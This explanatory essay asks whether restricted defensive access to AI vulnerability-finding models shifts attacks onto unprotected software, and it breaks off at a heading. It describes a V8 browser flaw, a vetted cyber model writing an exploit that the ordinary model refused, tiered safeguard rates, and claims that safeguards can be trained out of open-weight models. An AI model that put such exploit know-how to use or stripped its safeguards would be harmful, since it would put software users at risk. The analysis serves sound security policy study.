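# Does restricted defensive AI access displace risk onto unprotected software?

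## What is restricted defensive access, and what would it mean for it to displace risk?

Restricted defensive access means giving a capable AI model only to chosen or vetted defenders, for a time or for certain uses. AI companies took it up in 2026, when their models became very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone do what the software should forbid. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations early use of the model Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had opened its own programme two months earlier, and Google followed in September.

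When these programmes began, they did not include the makers of most software, such as small vendors, volunteers and companies that sell in only one country. If browsers, operating systems and cloud platforms become harder to break into, attackers may target these other products instead. Criminologists call this displacement, as when a burglar finds a new lock on one house and tries the one next door. Whether it happens with software is an empirical question, but a confusing one because people use "displacement" to mean at least three different things.

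### One flaw, from discovery to patch

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 contains a compiler that speeds code up, partly by removing safety checks that seem unnecessary. In one place, it wrongly skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value became a very large number. The compiler had also removed the test that would have stopped a web page from using that number as a position far beyond the end of a list. A malicious page could therefore read or overwrite memory outside the list, and perhaps run the attacker's code inside Chrome's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

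An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. One vulnerability is rarely enough to exploit a modern browser. OpenAI's model GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which had found the compiler flaw, also found a second one that got past a further barrier inside V8. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and withholds the details until a fix is out, often with a deadline of about 90 days to keep the maker from ignoring the report. Many large makers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such reports. Google fixed the flaw, which was assigned CVE-2026-15903. A CVE is the standard public identifier and record of a disclosed vulnerability.

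A published fix protects a computer only once the corrected software is running on it. Chrome downloads updates automatically, but the old version keeps running until the user restarts the browser, and every other product that contains a copy of V8 must be fixed separately. On other systems, installing a fix takes more work. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's developers published the fix, a single added check, on 25 March 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic announced the discovery. An attacker can still crash an affected firewall if its administrator has not applied the fix.

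Zero-day exploitation is the use of a vulnerability before its public disclosure, when defenders have had zero days to react. N-day exploitation happens n days after disclosure. (Anthropic uses "zero-day" for any flaw that the developers do not yet know about, so the thousands of zero-days it credits to Mythos Preview are discovered flaws, not attacks.) A published fix helps n-day attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. AI speeds up the rest of the work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a demonstration in which a user gave the model the public notices of a flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, and asked for a working exploit. The ordinary version of GPT‑5.5 refused, while the version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit.

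Researchers look for evidence that attackers have used a flaw in catalogues of "known exploited vulnerabilities" (KEVs). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps one, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a longer one. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE, if there is reliable evidence of attacks, and if users can do something clear about it, such as install an update. A flaw in an abandoned program with a few thousand users can easily fail all three tests. The catalogues therefore cover such programs least well, which makes it hard to tell from them whether attackers have moved there.

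### Who got access, and when

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back to give defenders a head start in finding and fixing vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In the earlier *Expanding Project Glasswing*, dated 2 June 2026, the company said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly with no safeguards against misuse. The early end of that range fell at the beginning of December 2026. Willison, a software developer with no part in the programme, remarked that calling your own model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade.

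Anthropic first gave access to a small group. On 7 April its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others were four makers of operating systems and cloud platforms (Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services), the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, three sellers of network and security products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, to scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

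About 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, joined on 2 June. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, which the first group had hardly covered. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it will always exclude software like a payroll program that four thousand firms use in one country.

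The restrictions then began to loosen. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which made the underlying model broadly available but blocked "dual-use" cyber work, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. The US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version without those blocks, but by 21 August any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. These customers could not question the model and received only a list of findings with suggested patches. Anthropic reasoned that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and customers who only receive findings and patches cannot ask for an exploit.

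On 6 October came a larger change, which the company set out in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The generally available models would go on blocking most cyber work, and anyone who needed more could apply for one of three tiers:

- Defense Access, for incident response, malware analysis and the checking of suspected vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
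- Red Team Access, for writing exploits and for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access, for the same sort of testing on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government, and the existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

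In October, Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, listed several possible grounds for refusal, including the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the military or intelligence customers it might serve. Anthropic promised an answer within seven business days. According to the page's later version, by early December the target for Defense Access was two days, the tier included the newer Mythos 5.2, and an individual open-source maintainer could gain access with a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work. The login requirements become stricter from 15 December. Anthropic also started a free scanning service for open-source projects on 8 October. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

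OpenAI started earlier and let more people in. It announced its scheme on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, it added tiers, with a model called GPT‑5.4‑Cyber for the highest tier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list. By 7 May there were three levels: the ordinary GPT‑5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a limited preview for those who protect critical infrastructure. In the React demonstration, only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber would build a tool to test the exploit on a live target.

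In August OpenAI brought the scheme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer guardrails, and Daybreak Red gives them the specialised cyber models. OpenAI tested how often each model would go along with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, in the Red tier, completed 95.0% of them, while the general model completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without any. A defender with Blue access can therefore search for flaws and check patches, but gets hardly more help than the public does in proving that a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that firms such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco may build the models into the products and services they sell. Some protection can therefore reach a company that never applied for access.

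OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by 3 September. The company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it intended to reach groups including water systems, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. A week later, it promised to approve every verified government body for the Blue tier. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explained that GPT‑6 Astra, released the same month, had exploit creation blocked. OpenAI released a specialised version on 5 November, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* described the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that this version went first to a select group of Red customers, while more organisations and some individual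 researchers got early use of Astra through Blue. Google also gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

Software is protected if its makers or maintainers benefit from restricted access, and unprotected otherwise. The boundary was fairly clear in April, when about fifty organisations had access, but it has since blurred. A project can now benefit without access, because Glasswing partners scan open-source code they did not write, and a maintainer without access in July can have it by Christmas. Still, Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and the known membership lists are far shorter. The software most clearly left unprotected has nobody to apply for access, read the findings and write the fixes.

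### Three claims that go by one name

"Restricted access displaces risk" might mean that attackers move to unprotected software, that outside security researchers change what they work on, or that the exposure gap (the difference in security between protected and unprotected software) widens without anyone changing their behavior. These claims need different evidence, and each compares the actual world with a hypothetical one, such as a world where no defender or attacker has a model like Mythos Preview, or one where everyone got it on the same day.

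| Claim | Compare restricted access with | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers move | No AI for anyone | Attacks on unprotected software rise as attacks on protected software fall, with the same groups or methods appearing in both |
| Outside researchers move | AI for everyone | The same people report fewer flaws in one kind of software and more in the other |
| The exposure gap widens and nobody moves | No AI for anyone | Repeated scans find fewer flaws left in protected software and as many as ever in unprotected software, while attackers and researchers keep to their old targets |

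When the question is about changing a programme, the baseline can be the restricted access that existed before the change. An evaluation of the October tiers, for example, would compare them with the narrower access in September.

Only the first claim describes displacement in the strict sense, meaning attacks on unprotected targets that happen because other targets were protected. Suppose that with no AI for anyone, there would be 100 attacks a year on protected software and 50 on unprotected software, and that under restricted access there are 60 and 70. Protection has prevented 40 attacks on protected software, and unprotected software has had 20 more, so the displaced share is 20/40, or one half. The total has still fallen from 150 to 130. If attacks on unprotected software had instead fallen to 40, that would be the opposite effect, called a diffusion of benefits. This could happen if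 attackers gave up or if fixes to shared code reached other products.

These figures also show how difference-in-differences, a standard method, can give the wrong answer. It compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, assuming that the treated group would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the untreated group. Here it gives −40 − 20 = −60, which overstates the true protective effect by half because some of the attacks moved to the untreated group. A researcher would need another comparison group, too remote from the protected software to attract the attackers who left it.

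A rise in attacks on small products is also weak evidence of displacement by itself. Attackers have AI tools too, though weaker ones, and attacks everywhere become easier as these tools improve. Small vendors would see more attacks even if browsers had stayed as weak as they were in March. Figures from before April are therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a world with no AI.

The choice of baseline can determine whether restricted access appears to have harmed or helped small vendors. Suppose that Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April and that attackers had then made 200 attacks on the unprotected group. The 70 attacks under restricted access would be fewer than under general release, but still more than if no such model existed. People who disagree about Glasswing may well be using different baselines.

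Restricted access could push outside researchers, who look for flaws in products they did not make, towards smaller products or away from them. These researchers include bounty hunters, academics and the staff of security firms. Once a model has cleared the easier flaws out of Chrome, a bounty hunter without access may do better with small products. But the tools and the money may instead draw researchers to the big products and leave the others with less scrutiny than before. The right baseline is a world where everyone has the AI, because the restriction changes which researchers have it. Comparing restricted access with a world without AI would mix its effect with that of a flood of AI-assisted reports that began before Glasswing. Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, as saying he spent hours a day on such reports and that many were really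 good.

Bounty records and the credits on CVE entries often name the finder, so they could reveal a shift that CVE counts alone could not. A jump in CVEs for an obscure product means that someone is examining it, but that person may be a defender. Whether the attention helps depends on whether anyone will write a fix, because n-day attackers can exploit a published flaw that remains unpatched.

The easiest of the three claims to believe is that the security gap between protected and unprotected software widens. Compared with a world with no AI, this follows almost automatically if the programmes work at all, because they remove flaws from protected software while flaws elsewhere remain. The unprotected software does not become any worse, and its users may notice nothing for months. It is less clear that the gap widens compared with a world where everyone has the AI. Small makers would have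 had the model from the start, but a volunteer with no time to write fixes would have gained little from it, and attackers would have had it on the same day.

The gap becomes dangerous when the head start ends. Once attackers have comparable models without safeguards, protected software will be partly repaired, while unprotected software will be much as it was in April. Attacks on unprotected software could then rise steeply, and a chart of them would look the same whether or not risk had been displaced. The difference depends on whether the rise would have happened even if the big vendors had fixed nothing. If so, protection elsewhere did not drive attackers to that software, and the failing of restricted access was that it did not reach those products in time.

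## Why might attackers move to unprotected software, and when would they not?

Attackers who want money will leave a hardened product if another product pays better, which depends on how many people use it, how much each victim is worth and how much it costs to break in. A small model with invented numbers helps to clarify this, partly because it includes a case where unprotected software is heavily attacked even though no attackers have moved to it.

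### One attacker and two products

Suppose an attacker is deciding whether to look for a flaw in some product and build an exploit for it. The expected return on the project is

q·N·v − F

where q is the chance of getting a working flaw, N is the number of installations the attack reaches, v is what the attacker makes from each one, and F is the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. The attacker pays F even if the search fails. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use almost the same formula, without the q, to ask how large language models (LLMs) will change the business of hacking.

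Product A is popular and product B is a niche product.

| Product | q | N | v | F | Expected takings (q·N·v) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before hardening | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | $1 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| A, after hardening | 0.2 | 1,000,000 | $1 | $300,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| B | 0.8 | 50,000 | $1 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

An attacker who can run only one project picks A. Then A's maker gets early access to a strong model and fixes many of the flaws it finds, which lowers q from 0.5 to 0.2. Attacking A now loses money on average, so the attacker moves to B. This is displacement in the strict sense, because the attacker would have left B's users alone if A had stayed weak.

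If we measure harm by the attacker's takings, total expected harm still falls from $500,000 to $40,000, and only 8% of the original harm has moved to B. (Victims often lose more than attackers gain, for instance when ransomware shuts a firm down for a week, so the true figures would be higher for both products.) Someone who counted attack projects instead would see one fewer against A and one more against B, and would report complete displacement. Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities make this mistake easy because browser flaws and booking system flaws each get one entry.

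The 8% figure assumes that the attacker can run only one project, however small. Suppose instead that the limit is money, and the attacker has $300,000 to spend on A or on ten products like B. Before the hardening, A is still the best use of the money, with an expected profit of $200,000 against $100,000 for the ten niche products together. After the hardening, the attacker goes after all ten and expects to take $400,000, so 80% of the harm has moved. Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, because each small program takes less work to break than a browser but still needs its own exploit and its own way of reaching victims.

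The attacker leaves A once it becomes less profitable than B, which happens when q drops below 0.31, even if A would still be profitable to attack. If another product were nearly as valuable as A and no better protected than before, even a little hardening of A would move most of the harm to that product. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a paper by Florêncio and Herley on why most internet users escape harm, gives an example from payment cards. Researchers had found an elegant way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which did not have PIN protection.

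Software attackers have fewer such options, because the first members of Project Glasswing included the makers of Chrome, Safari, Edge, Windows and the iPhone. An attacker who gives up on one of these products will find that its closest substitutes are also getting harder to break. The remaining products are mostly smaller, which favours the 8% kind of displacement over the 80% kind unless attackers can work through many small products at once.

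### Why small products have mostly escaped

Although B was less worth attacking than A in the example, it was still worth attacking. Many real products of B's size have not been. Carlini and colleagues explain this with fixed costs. Before looking for flaws in a program, an attacker has to take it apart and understand it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Popular programs do cost more to break, because others have already tested them well. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users is therefore probably much cheaper than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

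Delivery has fixed costs too. Florêncio and Herley point out that a hypothetical spammer who can reach 350 million people for $100 could not reach 3.5 million for $1. According to Carlini and colleagues, honest researchers also tend to ignore small products, because attackers seldom target them and the makers rarely offer a bounty or even have a contact for security reports.

The value of each victim matters just as much. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, reports that criminals could sell access to hacked computers in rich countries for roughly $100 to $180 per thousand. At those prices, the 40,000 machines an attacker expects to get from B would bring in $4,000 to $7,200, far less than the $30,000 cost of breaking in. These prices are old and are for ordinary home computers.

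Business software can be worth attacking even if it has few users. Suppose 4,000 firms use a payroll program, and a ransomware gang could make $1,000 from each on average. N·v is then $4 million, four times the figure for A with its million users. Fixed costs hardly protect such a product, and it could have been a good target long before anybody hardened a browser. So "niche" in the fixed-cost argument has to mean products whose users are together worth little to an attacker, a narrower group than products with few users.

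Florêncio and Herley's numbers and Carlini and colleagues' comparison of the two applications are illustrations. The best evidence that fixed costs influence attackers comes from Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. They reason that people who attack large numbers of machines will keep using an old exploit while it is profitable, because a new one requires a big upfront investment. In their model, patching gradually reduces the number of machines the old exploit can reach, and the attacker invests again when the remaining machines no longer yield enough profit. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is more expensive.

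To test this, they used attacks that the security firm Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers, following each computer for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar systems to see whether the later attack used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. It usually did, in every type of software they examined. An attack on a new vulnerability became more likely than another attack on the old one only after about 800 days. They also predicted that attackers would write an exploit for a different version of a program before writing a second one for the same version. This held for browser plug-ins, but the results for server software were mixed. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had already found that a single vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks on each software version, and that attackers used an exploit for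 two years before replacing it.

These results suggest that attackers may be slow to leave a product even after its maker has fixed it. Suppose the attacker already has an exploit for A when the fix comes out. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines. At that pace, about 100,000 of A's million installations are still vulnerable after six months. That is twice B's total, and the attacker can reach them without paying for a new exploit. Chrome updates much faster, so this applies more to servers and firewalls.

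The Symantec data are from 2013 or earlier, when writing an exploit took a skilled person. They also concern when attackers change exploits, not which software they target after giving up on a hardened product. An attacker who finally invests in something new might well buy another exploit for A.

### When finding flaws becomes cheap

In the next case, F falls by nine tenths for both products, as it might with a good vulnerability-finding model, and the attacker runs every profitable project.

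| Product | F | Expected profit if A is weak (q = 0.5) | Expected profit if A is hardened (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $470,000 | $170,000 |
| B | $3,000 | $37,000 | $37,000 |

The attacker goes after B in either case. B's users can expect to lose $40,000 that they would have kept when finding flaws was expensive, but hardening A did not cause this loss. It saved A's users $300,000.

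Displacement can happen only if attackers are passing up a profitable attack because they are busy with a better one. If they already carry out every profitable attack, protecting one piece of software cannot move them to another.

Easier discovery of vulnerabilities could also explain a rise in attacks on the long tail, the very many products that each have few users or few maintainers. If displacement is the cause, attacks should rise after a popular product becomes harder to break, mainly on products that the same attackers can turn to. If easier discovery is the cause, attacks should rise when attackers get better tools, including in kinds of software where nobody has hardened the market leader.

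Cheap discovery can also make attackers less willing to move. If F falls by nine tenths but the attacker can still run only one project, A is the better target even after hardening, by $170,000 to $37,000. A's maker would then have to get q below 0.067 to drive this attacker away, compared with 0.31 before F fell.

Even if exploits are free, criminals might be short of other resources. Herley notes that turning a stolen bank password into cash is hard because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves therefore need money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that no bank can reverse. A thief can use each mule only once or twice. If a gang has plenty of exploits but too few mules, hardening A frees some of the gang's mules for thefts from B's customers, so displacement is possible again.

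AI might also ease this sort of shortage. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet operate a bank's website through the kind of code an attacker could plant in a web page, and it completed the steps of a $500 transfer for about $3 of model time. But the bank's extra confirmation step for new recipients would have stopped a real thief.

AI could also raise v. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers profit from effort on individual victims only when those victims are worth much more than average, which rules out nearly everyone. Carlini and colleagues think LLMs could change this by searching each victim's messages and photos for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. If this doubled v to $2, B's expected profit would rise from $10,000 to $50,000 with no change in F.

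### How cheap has it become?

Carlini and colleagues tested the claim about cheap discovery on a small scale. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search for flaws in the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 extensions as vulnerable. The researchers confirmed 19 of these, three of which had high-severity flaws.

One extension took instructions from a web domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could have bought the domain and used it to change what the extension's users saw on other websites, including their bank's. The researchers wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, and only one replied and fixed the problem.

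Running the model on all 200 extensions cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per serious one, but the authors concluded that such attacks were unlikely to be profitable yet. Companies with millions of users were paying an average bounty of only $501 for this type of flaw, so a flaw that affected a few hundred people could not be worth much.

The $270 also leaves out people's time. The AI model could not build working exploits, so the researchers had to check all 54 reports by hand. If each check had taken an hour at $100 an hour, the cost per confirmed flaw would have been about $300 instead of $14. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn against treating suspected flaws, confirmed flaws and working exploits as the same product. AI can make suspected flaws very cheap to find while a reliable exploit against a well-defended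 target stays expensive. F has to cover every cost up to the working exploit. If scanning code is a third of F, cutting the cost of scanning by 90% reduces F by only 30%, and the price of attacking B falls from $30,000 to $21,000.

However, this part of the 2025 experiment is out of date. OpenAI's models for vetted defenders can now write working exploits, and they should easily handle the small extensions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined. F stays high for attackers increasingly because they cannot use the best models and the weaker ones still fail at some tasks.

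Restricted access lowers q for protected software and slows the fall in F by keeping strong models away from attackers. Those are the conditions in which the attacker in the first example moved from A to B. When attackers get comparable models, F drops and B comes under attack regardless of what has happened to A, so displacement is most likely during the head start. But an attacker who can manage only one project at a time will attack only one of ten products like B, while an attacker with cheap exploits and enough people to use them will attack all ten. Most small products are therefore safer during the head start, even with some displacement.

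In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect attacks on the long tail whatever is done about popular products. AI agents can try thousands of neglected systems at almost no extra cost, they argue, so it hardly matters if most attempts fail. The formula supports this, since with F at $300, B would be worth attacking at any q above 0.006.

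They also argue that restrictions stop working once capable models are widely available, since attackers can download open-weight models and train the safeguards out of them. They conclude that defenders should build hacking agents and use them in controlled settings to learn where attacks will come. Their position paper was written two months before Glasswing, and its figures are scores on security benchmarks, which measure what agents can do but provide little evidence about whether attackers would make money. The prediction is plausible, but so far Carlini and colleagues' 200 extensions are a better guide to the costs than the paper is.

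### Attackers with other plans

The attacker in the example would take money from anyone. Florêncio and Herley deliberately leave out attackers who want a particular victim, and Allodi and colleagues treat them as a separate group. A foreign intelligence service that wants one ministry's emails looks for the best way into that ministry, regardless of how many other people use the product it attacks.

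Suppose the emails are worth $5 million to the service, with q and F as before. The expected return from getting in through A is $2.2 million before the hardening and $0.7 million after it, compared with $3.97 million through B. If the ministry runs B, the spies would have gone through B from the start. If it does not, they stay with A and accept worse odds. Hardening A displaces nothing in either case. It could displace attacks by a service that spies on fifty ministries, because one exploit for A may work on all of them. Without that exploit, the service may have to break whatever smaller products each ministry uses.

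Criminals have more freedom and can change methods instead of products. Pesoli and colleagues cite two reports on how break-ins begin. In Verizon's 2025 report, attackers exploited a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, abused login credentials in 22% and used phishing in 16%. Among the incidents the security firm Mandiant investigated and could trace to an entry method, 33% began with an exploited vulnerability, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with phishing. An attacker who can no longer break into A might buy stolen passwords for its users' accounts. The harm then stays with the protected product's customers, and a researcher who looks only for newly exploited software will miss it.

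Some attacks will stop instead of moving. Florêncio and Herley calculate what a thief could earn by guessing that people use their dog's name as their bank password. If 1% of people do so, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find, the thief gets into one account for every million people attacked, and has to share it with every other thief who tries the same attack. People with this weak password escape because too few others are vulnerable to make the attack worthwhile.

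The same can happen with software if one attack works on several products. Suppose a single $300,000 exploit worked on both A and B. With A's users protected, B's 50,000 installations could bring in at most $50,000, so the attacker would drop the project, and B's users would benefit from A's protection without having their own. This diffusion of benefits is most plausible where products share code.

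Florêncio and Herley contrast their account with another model from security economics, the "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker always breaks into whoever has the least protection. That model would predict strong displacement onto unprotected software. Whether it applies depends on the attacker's costs. If the attacker can cheaply identify the weak targets and attack only them, those targets are at serious risk. If attacking a few targets costs nearly as much as attacking everyone, the weak ones may be safe as long as there are not many of them. Cheap AI discovery of vulnerabilities lowers the cost of attacking a few targets, which brings conditions closer to the weakest-target game.

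Small products are also unprofitable if many attackers target them. If two people break into B and split its expected $40,000, each spends $30,000 to earn $20,000. Attackers who leave A would have to spread out over many products, and some would find none worth attacking.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, study this kind of crowding in a model where both malicious and well-meaning hackers choose which system to examine. Their main result concerns systems that are difficult or risky to examine, for instance because the maker hides the code or threatens researchers with lawsuits. Hackers who expect only a small reward avoid these systems. Selling or using an exploit generally pays better than reporting a flaw, so the hackers who remain are more often malicious. With enough hackers in the model, a malicious one is more likely to find the first flaw in a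 closed system than in an open one.

Park and Park derive this result mathematically and do not test it on data. If it holds in practice, an obscure commercial program could be at risk even if few attackers look at it, because so few friendly researchers do. Park and Park assume that attackers and friendly researchers are equally skilled. Restricted access gives friendly researchers an advantage, but that helps the obscure program only if an approved defender chooses to examine it.

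### When attackers cannot see what has been scanned

The calculations so far assume that attackers know q, but a company can scan its own code without telling anyone and may release the fixes in a routine update. An attacker who does not know that A's q has fallen to 0.2 will keep spending $300,000 per attempt on A until enough failures make the change obvious. Attackers would therefore move months after the hardening, and a researcher who compared the weeks before and after a programme's launch would see no displacement.

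Keeping scans secret can also protect products that nobody has scanned. Suppose there are many products like B, where scanning would lower q from 0.8 to 0.2, and attackers cannot tell which makers have scanned their code. If a third have, the average q is 0.6, and the expected profit from attacking one of these products is 0.6 × 50,000 × $1 − $30,000, which is zero. If more than a third have, attackers should leave the whole group alone.

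Herley's work shows how hard it can be to tell good targets from bad ones. If only one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. Unscanned software is far more common than that, so picking it out would be much easier.

This kind of protection probably wouldn't last if vulnerabilities became cheap to find. If F were $3,000, the niche products would be profitable targets even if all of them had been scanned, with an expected return of $7,000 each. An attacker with a good model can also scan a product before paying for an exploit, and stop if the scan finds nothing.

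Attackers can easily tell that some software is unprotected. Anyone can look up when an open-source project last released an update, and if that was in 2019, nobody has been fixing the flaws a scan would find. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects attackers to concentrate on legacy software if defenders can find its flaws but cannot reliably patch them. This is an opinion, but the formula supports it, because q stays high and attackers can see that it does. He is less worried about programs that an AI writes for a single organisation, since outsiders usually have no copy to analyse. Such a program may have many flaws and no protection, but attacking it may still cost more than it would earn.

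## What happens to nearby targets when some are protected against crime?

Criminologists have studied for more than thirty years whether crime moves elsewhere when it is blocked in one place. They usually find no sign that it does, and they find displacement about as often as diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among nearby unprotected targets. Most of this evidence is about streets, so it may not apply to software. When researchers checked whether offenders switched from one target to another, however, as attackers would by moving from browsers to payroll programs, they found displacement somewhat more often than diffusion.

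### Six kinds of displacement

A burglar who finds a new lock on a door can go to another neighbourhood (a change of place), come back on another day (time), pick a house with an old lock on the same street (target), break a window (method) or take up shoplifting instead (type of crime). Criminologists also count a change of offender as displacement, as when the police arrest a drug dealer and a rival takes over the customers.

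An attacker might change targets, such as by switching from attacking a browser to attacking a small company's booking system, or change methods, such as by starting to buy stolen passwords. Researchers have studied these changes much less than changes of place, which are easier to track because police records include each crime's location.

To measure whether crime has moved elsewhere, researchers count crimes before and after a scheme in three areas: the treated area A, a surrounding ring B where offenders could most easily go, and a control area C that resembles A but that the scheme does not affect. A common measure, the weighted displacement quotient, divides the change in B/C by the change in A/C. Suppose crimes in A fall from 200 to 140, crimes in B rise from 100 to 110, and crimes in C stay at 1,000. B/C rises by 0.01 and A/C falls by 0.06, so the quotient is about −0.17, meaning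 that displacement to B offset a sixth of the fall in A. If crimes in B had instead fallen to 90, the quotient would be about +0.17, indicating that the scheme's benefits had spread to B, which is called a diffusion of benefits.

The answer depends a good deal on how the ring is drawn. Those ten extra crimes would have been lost in ordinary variation if the ring normally had 10,000, and they would not have been counted at all if they had happened just outside it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds, in its guide for police departments, *The Evidence on Displacement*, that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

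Researchers could also ask offenders what they do, but they seldom have. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

### What 102 evaluations found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is one of the most comprehensive reviews. It covers situational crime prevention, which tries to change the circumstances of a crime, for instance with locks or lighting, rather than the offender's character. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, and many allowed several. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the data in each check were "consistent with" either effect, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented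 Policing's *Appendix A*.

| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The claim that diffusion is as common as displacement comes from the bottom row, where the two are level only because of the row for place. In the other 300 checks, displacement turned up 84 times and diffusion 52 times. One plausible reason for the difference is that offenders don't know exactly where a police scheme ends, so they also avoid the surrounding streets, but they can often see which car has a steering wheel lock.

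I would not rely much on the difference between 26 cases and 19, especially since several checks can come from one study. Still, the reassuring half of the review is mostly evidence about neighbouring streets, and there is no obvious sense in which a payroll program and Chrome are neighbours.

Guerette and Bowers could compare the change in crime nearby with the change in the treated area in only 13 of the evaluations. When crime did move to nearby areas in these, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction in the treated area, so the schemes still reduced crime overall.

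The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes some cases that are closer to computer crime than street robbery is. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no increase in a range of other crimes that the fraudsters might have taken up. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced crime there without any sign of more bank robberies.

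The Center expects displacement mainly when offenders are strongly motivated and know of other targets nearby that suit their skills. If the local supermarket installs cameras, a casual shoplifter won't travel across town to steal. A ransomware gang, by contrast, commits crime for a living and can reach a huge number of other victims over the internet.

### Police patrols in Bogotá and Fortaleza

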